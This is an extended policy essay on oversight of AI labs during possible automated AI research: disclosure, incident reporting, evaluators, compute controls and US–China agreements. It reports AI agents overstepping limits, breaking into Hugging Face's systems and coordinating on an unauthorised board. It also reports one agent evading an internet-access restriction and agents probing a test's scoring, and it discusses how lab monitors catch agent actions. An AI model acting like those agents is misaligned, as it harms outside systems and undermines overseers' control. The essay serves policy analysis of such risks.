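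IFP has drawn up the more detailed list of what companies should publish. It covers:

- general abilities of AI systems, including systems in internal use;
- performance on the tasks that make up AI research;
- how far each company has automated its own research;
- how the company manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the specification that describes how its model should behave.

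Outsiders could judge how far ahead a company's internal models are by comparing their test results with those of its public models. They could judge how much of the supervision is real from records of how often people review or correct an AI's work. IFP generally prefers publication, but would have especially sensitive information go only to the government.

IFP wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish the measurements, rather than a law that compels them to. It sees this as a return to older habits, such as in 2020, when OpenAI described in detail how it had designed and trained GPT-3. IFP also thinks leading companies in America and China already know most of the industry-wide technical facts, so publishing them would not help a rival much. But that does not give a company a reason to publish unflattering figures about itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026),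 OpenAI argues for a stricter rule, under which it and others would have a duty to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that tests of AI ability may not reflect what happens in a real laboratory and can't show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. They propose additional measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips, so it is most useful alongside other measures.

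OpenAI and Anthropic already publish behaviour specifications for their models, and IFP wants Congress to make publication compulsory. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares this transparency to ingredient labels on food. He thinks that if a company controls a huge workforce of AI systems, people deserve to know exactly what values it gives them. In *AI 2027*, however, OpenBrain can write a specification but has no reliable way to check whether its models have internalised it. Publication therefore shows what a company intends and gives outsiders a standard for judging a model's behaviour.

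IFP supports incident-reporting provisions in two federal bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require it to state whether internal use played a part. The developer would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Of all these proposals, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest to providing a warning of an intelligence explosion. It would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong.

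A company can't report problems its managers don't know about, and it might not report those they want to hide. Whistleblower protection helps in both cases by making it safer for employees to report problems themselves. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, violations of law or dangers to the public. The last category matters most inside a laboratory, because a company may be taking a serious risk without breaking any law. But legal protection works only if someone who is worried still has access to the evidence. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain loses its safety-minded staff, which would have made even a good law less effective.

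### Auditors, evaluators and a committee with subpoenas

An outside audit can reveal weaknesses in a laboratory's assessment of its own risks. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and its coarse questions. It also pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially long before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked.

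Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR also published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes the expected changes into account. METR still had serious objections. This work is useful, and no company could credibly do it for itself, but it came late. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR published it in May, after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April.

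An evaluator working inside the company could keep up better. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access to its systems, data and internal processes as its employees have.

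Such evaluators could read a memo like the one about Agent-4 on the day someone wrote it, and could check whether daily practice matches the published safety framework. But they work there by invitation, and an organisation that wants to keep its access, and whose staff may hope for jobs at the company, has reasons to soften its criticism. Using several organisations reduces this risk. A right to publish without the company's approval would reduce it further, as would a law preventing the company from ending an evaluator's access after a critical report.

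A government evaluator would not need an invitation from the company. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), based on an earlier proposal for a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute suggested $50 to $100 million. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy even more important than its size. Under its plan, CAISI would place its own staff inside AI companies and have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. It could also sign contracts with the companies, for instance to subsidise computing power for their safety teams. Such subsidies could compromise CAISI, since an agency that pays for part of a company's safety work has a stake in reporting that the work is going well.

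Marsh also proposes a small joint committee of both houses of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, to investigate the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It could hold hearings, demand confidential information from company leaders and employ its own experts. Members of Congress hold different views and don't all leave office with the president, which makes them harder to capture than a single agency. Marsh admits that hiring will be difficult, because government pay is low and an administration may choose people for their loyalty. More expertise in government could also help a president take control of the industry, but Marsh considers that a smaller danger than company leaders concentrating power in secret.

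### Binding duties and promises

Few of these measures are law. The table separates existing duties from bills and promises.

| Measure | Status in early October 2026 | Main content for laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Binding | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; protect whistleblowers |
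| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Explain decisions about internal use; report risks and incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill | Report internal models that can automate AI research |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill | Protect employees who report dangers |
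| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how companies can comply, but the legal duties apply whether or not they sign it. The AI Futures Project called the code "surprisingly thoughtful" in the title of a 2025 post. It is unclear how far these duties, like the rest of the AI Act, apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory.

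California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It protects employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. But IFP notes that neither California nor New York requires disclosure specifically about automated research, so a company can comply fully without revealing what share of its research AI does.

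President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so its value will depend on who chooses the auditors, whether they may publish their findings and whether a company that ignores them faces any consequences. About two weeks earlier, Ghaffary reports, Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

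### How much of AI research is automated

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on how much of its AI research and development is automated. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5, it works entirely alone. In August, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

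Anthropic relied heavily on its own models to produce these numbers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model, which may make the same mistakes as the first, assigned the automation level. Outsiders could check for such mistakes by rating a sample of the same tasks. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could also reproduce the index, with third parties validating it.

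Even if the index is accurate, it measures who does the work, and research may speed up much less than one might infer from the figure. Suppose that the 26 percent represents working time, that Claude does it instantly and that everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. This leaves out any help that Claude gives with the other tasks. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also put the overall speedup from existing systems at less than 50 percent. The commenter expected a dramatic acceleration only around the time of full automation, and on that view a modest speedup today is not evidence against an explosion later.

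OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day at list prices.

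These figures measure activity more than progress. An agent can spend a day on work that a person would have finished in an hour, or would not have started. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The company warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

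Other evidence from the companies has similar limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. Models have also saturated CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce published research from the original code and data, up from a success rate of about 20 percent 15 months earlier. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which experiment to run with the next month of computing power.

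If automation were already causing a large acceleration, AI abilities should be improving faster than before. IFP reports conflicting results. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the Mythos models began a steeper trend, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. The independent result deserves more weight, although Epoch AI can't include models that companies keep private. METR's simple forecast has AI automating more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

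According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

Anthropic also disclosed how it supervises its agents, about 30,000 of which work on its most-used internal platform at any time. A monitoring system checks every action, usually within seconds and before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human. Outsiders can't tell from these numbers whether the agents rarely misbehave or the monitors miss most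 misconduct. An embedded evaluator could find out by planting examples of misconduct and counting how many the monitors catch.

Raj adds that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic warns that safety work can take a lot of time without needing much computing power, so a low share does not prove neglect. A falling share over several years would be more informative.

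### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Kokotajlo sees the incident as the first real one to combine several kinds of behaviour that researchers had already seen separately.

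Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would have helped little during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report. Outside evaluators with access to the logs might have noticed the agents' role sooner, but only if they had looked for it.

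IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. To its credit, OpenAI published an account and allowed METR to investigate, but the victim had already made the attack public. A company whose agents caused damage only on its own network would find it easier not to disclose it.

OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its agents used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That summer, Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its post of August 31. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI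 had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that companies sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and a pause can be narrow. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's data, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Slowing one dangerous model may be what safety requires, but it hardly slows research as a whole. Limits on total research compute would do that more directly.

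### From a report to a decision

IFP wants CAISI, with advice from companies and outside experts, to write guidelines for acting on this information. The guidelines would define thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, officials and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research, public defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't think such a shift is justified now, and it doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance.

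That caution makes agreement easier, but it also recreates the problem the Oversight Committee faces in *AI 2027*. If nobody has committed to anything in advance, leaders will argue about each warning while a competitor catches up. A better rule would state who can order a temporary halt, on what evidence, and how long the halt lasts before someone else must review it. An ambiguous sign of misalignment could then lead to a short pause and further tests, even without proof that an AI system is working against its developers.

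Good security makes it less likely that China will steal a model, but Marsh observes that it can also hide progress from everyone else and so make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. Inspectors with proper clearance would partly solve this problem, but each one could leak or sell the company's secrets, so a laboratory can safely admit only a limited number. Kokotajlo's long-term plan avoids the trade-off by making nearly all frontier research public, but that would require an international agreement.

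Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research will cause an intelligence explosion, but they support transparency and whistleblower protection as part of resilience. The information disclosed would also test their view. If AI came to do nearly all of the work inside laboratories and Epoch AI still found no acceleration, that would be strong evidence for it.

People who see AI as normal technology have more reason to object when a report can trigger a halt. A threshold based on the share of work that is automated could stop research that has harmed nobody and may never speed up much. They could more easily accept a threshold based on a measured acceleration in AI abilities, because they expect that companies won't reach it soon. IFP hopes concrete thresholds will allow such compromises between people with different forecasts. But for someone who expects an explosion, waiting for measured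 acceleration could use up most of the time left to respond, especially if independent testers have never seen the fastest models.

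## Compute controls

Reports from laboratories include only what companies measure and choose to disclose. A government can observe computing hardware more directly, because 100,000 advanced chips fill a large building and draw more than 100 megawatts of power. An idea for a better algorithm is harder to detect because it can be sent in an email.

The chips also come from few suppliers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, such as TSMC's in Taiwan. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that a regulator can measure the chips' speed, memory and connections to each other. Few buyers can afford the chips in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies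 to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 percent of the country's GDP.

### Export limits

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, but later relaxed some of them. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, by November 2026 Nvidia could sell its older H20 and H200 chips to vetted Chinese firms, but not its stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from that older generation in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped without giving a reason.

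Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that these controls work. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories also name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Yet the paper puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones.

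There is good evidence that AI chips are smuggled into China, though the scale is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

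Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad because export law covered the sale of a chip and not its remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asia. On November 16, 2026, the American government moved to close this gap in the law. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and that data centres with American chips must check their customers more strictly. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that remote access had mattered.

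### Registering and tracking chips

To enforce an export limit, officials have to know where a chip goes after its first sale. A register of serial numbers helps but is easy to evade. According to a US indictment described by dpa-AFX, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two more reliable methods. In the first, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Governments could begin this immediately if they had access to the buildings. In the second, a mechanism on each chip provides remote evidence of its location, which would spare inspectors many visits.

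Smuggling concerns Kokotajlo for a different reason. His group's Plan A depends on America and China showing each other their chips, and in his 80,000 Hours interview he worries that even the Chinese government does not know where the smuggled ones are. If so, it could sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to prove that it has no secret project. He therefore says it is more important for China to be able to locate its own chips than for America to be able to locate them. He would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them, though he does not hold this opinion strongly.

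### Declared sites

Under a system of declared sites, each country lists its large data centres and lets others check the list. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that belong to big companies, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small firms' servers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The largest sites are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and governments should be able to find most other chips through suppliers' customer records. Both figures are the group's own estimates, from supplements to Plan A, and Kokotajlo calls the first "a bit uncertain".

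Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows how hard the 98.5 percent would be to reach. If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country has about 2 million, and inspectors could miss only 1.5 percent of them, or 30,000. Even if China declared every legal chip, inspectors would have to find 95 percent of the smuggled ones. Customer records would help little with these, because smugglers falsify them. Many of the smuggled chips may still be in large data centres, where inspectors could find them by other means, and chips from 2025 will make up a smaller share of the total each year. But a government could not yet safely rely on the 98.5 percent.

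Chips that inspectors miss are more dangerous in a hidden data centre than scattered across many small places. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across separate locations reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, even though it used advanced chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

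### Checking what the chips do

A declared site can legally hold 100,000 chips, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. They mainly need to distinguish training a model from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. They could, for example, look at how many chips are exchanging data, because large training runs need thousands of chips to do so constantly, while a much smaller group can serve a customer.

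Kokotajlo wants companies to develop kits that would prevent an existing data centre from doing large training runs while letting it continue to serve customers. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that engineers at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic design for checking work in more detail. The operator declares what its chips are working on. The inspectors then test the declaration with devices they add to the data centre, outside the chips, and with a separate group of computers. These computers could repeat a sample of the work and compare the results, and a strict limit on the data they can send out would protect the operator's secrets.

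Much of this equipment does not exist yet:

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Count chips and see whether any leave | Possible now |
| Switching chips off | Rule out all training while inspectors watch | Possible now, but stops all other use |
| Monitoring devices for new data centres | Show outsiders what a training site is doing | Not ready for large-scale use |
| Inference-only kits | Let existing sites serve customers but not train large models | Not yet built |
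| Private auditing device | Let a rival's AI inspect all activity and report only whether it breaks the rules | Not yet built |
| Shared verification data centre | Run checks on secret data in a place both sides trust | Not yet built |

Kokotajlo believes a crash programme could get the new transparent data centres working in six to 18 months. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate, that verification in data centres is possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort.

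The AI Futures Project's cost estimate is for the same unfinished equipment. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and later devices to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. On the $670 billion that American companies are spending this year, that would add $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion, which the industry could easily afford. But the estimate depends on the group's guesses about devices that nobody has mass-produced, and it excludes the cost of idle chips if governments act before the devices are ready. Kokotajlo says that America and China could start today by sending people to confirm that the chips are "cold and off", but customers would then have no service.

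Even a perfect inference-only kit would still allow some work on new models. An AI agent that designs experiments or writes code for the next model runs on a finished model, just like one that answers a customer's question. Reinforcement learning also partly uses inference, because the model has to produce many attempts before the developer can reward the good ones. Inspectors would need to know who is using the model and what happens to its output, which is harder to check than whether a large training run is under way.

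### Caps on training

Governments can also prohibit or supervise training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Inspectors can estimate the total operations in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 29 days. That is few chips by the industry's standards. In Epoch AI's account of the Chinese grey market, one seller described a single order of 2,000. A hidden site of this size would not need its own power station, so a low cap is much harder to police than a high one.

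A cap also needs rules about what counts as one training run. Otherwise a company could train a model up to the limit, call it finished and use it as the starting point for another. Counting all the computation that went into a model closes this loophole but requires inspectors to know the model's history.

### Limits on research compute

Kokotajlo's main proposal for domestic law is to limit the share of compute that leading AI companies use for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half of their computing budgets this way, and he would like a limit of 20 percent, with the rest for serving customers. He roughly estimates that this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent, and that prices for customers would fall a little because companies would have more capacity to sell.

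He expects this to be fairly easy to enforce, since officials would only need to know broadly what each data centre does. Separating research from service may be harder than he suggests. If a company's own researchers use its public model all day, the model is both serving users and helping to build its successor. The company would have to count that use as research, and so would any partner firm that did research on its behalf.

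A limit on the share of compute used for research would also let research compute grow as a company's total compute grows. Suppose a company cuts research from 50 to 20 percent of its compute. Research compute falls by 60 percent at once, but if the company doubles its total compute every year, research compute returns to its old level in about 16 months. Research would still have much less compute than it would have had without the limit. To stop research compute from growing at all, a government would have to lower the permitted share every year or set an absolute limit.

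Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, propose thresholds that would leave companies free to use their chips as they liked until automated research became too risky. But the government would need to be able to measure research compute before then, or it could not check whether companies had moved any of it to other uses.

### The dispute over a physical bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an objection that applies directly to chips. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect "constant erosion" of any nonproliferation regime because rival states can match leading models within months.

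Anthropic considers compute the essential ingredient and argues that talent, data and algorithms are of little use without enough of it. Its paper describes algorithmic improvements as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. Researchers discover these improvements by running experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

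These arguments are largely about different goals. Training the next leading model takes a very large number of the best chips, so export limits can delay a country that cannot get them. Copying an ability that already exists, such as last year's hacking tool, takes fewer chips every year, so chips are only a weak bottleneck for someone who wants to do that. Enriched uranium is different, because better published designs do not cut the amount needed for a bomb several-fold each year.

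The strength of the first kind of bottleneck is still uncertain. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones through four years of controls, which seems to support Kapoor and Narayanan. Anthropic replies that loopholes have kept the controls from getting a fair test. It forecasts that closing them could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but its competitors would lose most if they were closed. The rules of November 2026 will provide some evidence. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and the gap between the best models does not widen over the next few years, Anthropic's case will be much weaker.

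### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Existing abilities take less compute to reproduce over time, which also limits how long a training cap can work. Suppose today's leading model was trained with *r* times as much compute as the cap allows. If better algorithms and data make each operation *g* times as productive every year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap is equivalent to one today with *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much compute. The capped run matches today's leading model when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *r*, after ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years.

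With a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a leading model trained on 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, *r* is 500. The last column shows how long it takes to match a future model that would need 100 times as much compute as today's leading model.

| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Years to match today's leading model | Years to match a model that needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
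| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Making the cap ten times lower gains only about two years if *g* is 3, and less than seven months if *g* is 60.

The three rates are illustrative, and the true one is very uncertain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024) for the claim that models trained with a given amount of compute become rapidly more capable over time. They accept that a model trained at their proposed cap could be much stronger by the time an agreement takes effect. Alexander's earlier estimate that algorithms have supplied about half of AI scaling since 2020 would put *g* close to the yearly growth factor in training compute, or about 4 if companies had quadrupled that compute each year.

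Comparing individual models can give a much higher *g*. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 five months later with about a tenth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, *g* would be about 250. But this figure rests on a speculative estimate for a single pair of models, and Moonshot could also have saved compute by training on stronger models' answers.

This last possibility matters for a cap because part of the measured gain may depend on someone else having built a larger model. If nobody is allowed to build larger models, there are no better answers to copy. Progress would also slow if a cap came with limits on research compute, since researchers could run fewer experiments. Anthropic's description of algorithms as a product of compute supports this. A government should therefore not assume that past values of *g* would continue under a strict worldwide cap.

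It could keep the permitted level of ability constant by lowering the cap as efficiency improves. At *g* = 6, the cap would have to fall to 1/36 of its original level within two years, so the 1,000 chips in the earlier example would become 28. Better chips would reduce the number further. Alexander concedes that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, rivals can no longer verify an agreement, because anyone could hide a few such machines. He thinks stopping this trend completely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of economic progress.

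Scher and colleagues would restrict training and also some research into algorithms. Restricting research addresses the cause of the problem, but papers and conversations are much harder to monitor than data centres. It would also confirm Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that controls on hardware will lead to controls on what people may study.

### A software-only explosion

A software-only explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve algorithms on existing chips, would be the most serious difficulty for a cap. As the systems improved, *g* would rise. At the 50-fold speed of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the 5.7 years in the first row of the table would become about six weeks.

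A training cap alone would do little to prevent this, because the AI researchers would be doing inference and could test many ideas in training runs below the threshold. A limit on total research compute is more relevant. Agent-4 has an enormous number of chips for experiments and would progress more slowly with a small fraction of them. How much more slowly depends on whether clever researchers can make up for scarce compute, which is also what divides forecasters about an intelligence explosion in general.

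In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that if progress depends heavily on compute, an intelligence explosion will be slower and easier to govern, because governments can control it by watching large data centres. If a secret group with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, then the leading companies, which have far more chips, could probably do it in a few months. He concludes that people who worry about the secret group should be even more alarmed by the present situation.

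This is a good argument for acting soon, but it doesn't make controls more effective where they are hardest to enforce. If little compute is enough, a strict cap holds back only the developers who obey it, while a secret group gains on them. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting the monitored projects continue at a moderate pace, so that they stay ahead. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using a hidden 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. That estimate assumes that progress depends on compute. If it doesn't, the actual time could be far shorter.

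### A lead for one side or visibility for both

Supporters of compute controls want them for different purposes. Anthropic wants export controls to preserve an American lead. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are almost as good as American ones, and the Chinese government uses them for repression and cyberattacks.

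Anthropic argues that an American lead is also good for safety, because a close race pressures companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments hesitant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if America is far ahead. This is plausible, but a lead makes AI safer only if someone uses part of it to proceed more cautiously. The paper asks governments to tighten controls, punish copying and promote American exports, but it does not ask American companies to slow down once they are ahead.

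Plan A needs almost the opposite relationship with China, in which each power can see the other's compute and neither fears that it is about to lose. Kokotajlo suspects that American export controls have made cooperation less likely by encouraging smuggling and perhaps making China less willing to reach agreements. But a large American advantage could help his plan, since he thinks China may want a deal once its leaders realise they will not catch up.

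Kokotajlo and Anthropic agree that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American progress. Anthropic wants to stop them from copying it, but Kokotajlo thinks so much of it leaks out through public products, espionage and training on model answers that the most effective way to slow China is for America to slow down. Better enforcement in the coming years would make Anthropic's approach more promising. If Chinese companies continue to follow closely despite tighter rules, a unilateral American slowdown would shrink America's lead less than opponents of a slowdown fear.

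Kapoor and Narayanan judge export controls by what they are supposed to achieve. In 2025 they classed the controls as nonproliferation. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply, they took a milder view, calling the American chip controls a modest intervention because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep a lead in innovation. Their position does not require selling powerful chips to China, which Thompson had associated with treating AI as normal. They can accept export controls as ordinary industrial competition and still deny that the controls keep dangerous abilities from criminals, who can use an open-weight model a few months later without importing restricted chips.

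## International agreements to slow or stop AI development

A government that limits AI research at home may fall behind without making anyone safer if its rivals don't do the same. Researchers have proposed three main ways for the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, to deal with this problem. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence through threats of sabotage. MIRI published a draft agreement for a long ban in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a supervised slowdown, in July 2026.

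| | Deterrence by sabotage | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Nothing by law, but a state that tries to dominate others through AI risks an attack on its project | Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Rapid automated AI research, and AI above a ceiling that rises over time |
| Who enforces it | Each rival state | A council that starts with the US and China, supported by inspectors | Each country's own regulator, while other countries watch |
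| How it ends | No set end | When leaders judge that superintelligence is safe to build, possibly after decades | Around 2040, or later if AI is not yet safe |
| What happens if it fails | Sabotage may escalate to war | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the dangerous project | Countries destroy the data centres built under the deal |

### Threats without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) argues that a state which sees a rival approaching superintelligence will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. If both sides know this, neither gains much from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To reduce the risk of war, it suggests building data centres far from cities and making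 clear which projects would provoke an attack.

This approach needs no treaty or trust between states, but each must know how far the other's AI development has got. AI progress is harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or automating research. If the decisive progress takes only a few months, a government could easily attack too late or attack a harmless project.

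Deterrence also does little to make AI safer. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that racing countries will give up human oversight of automated research, because oversight slows the work from machine speed to human speed. The threat of sabotage may discourage a race, but countries would still need to work out how to develop AI safely.

### A ban that could last decades

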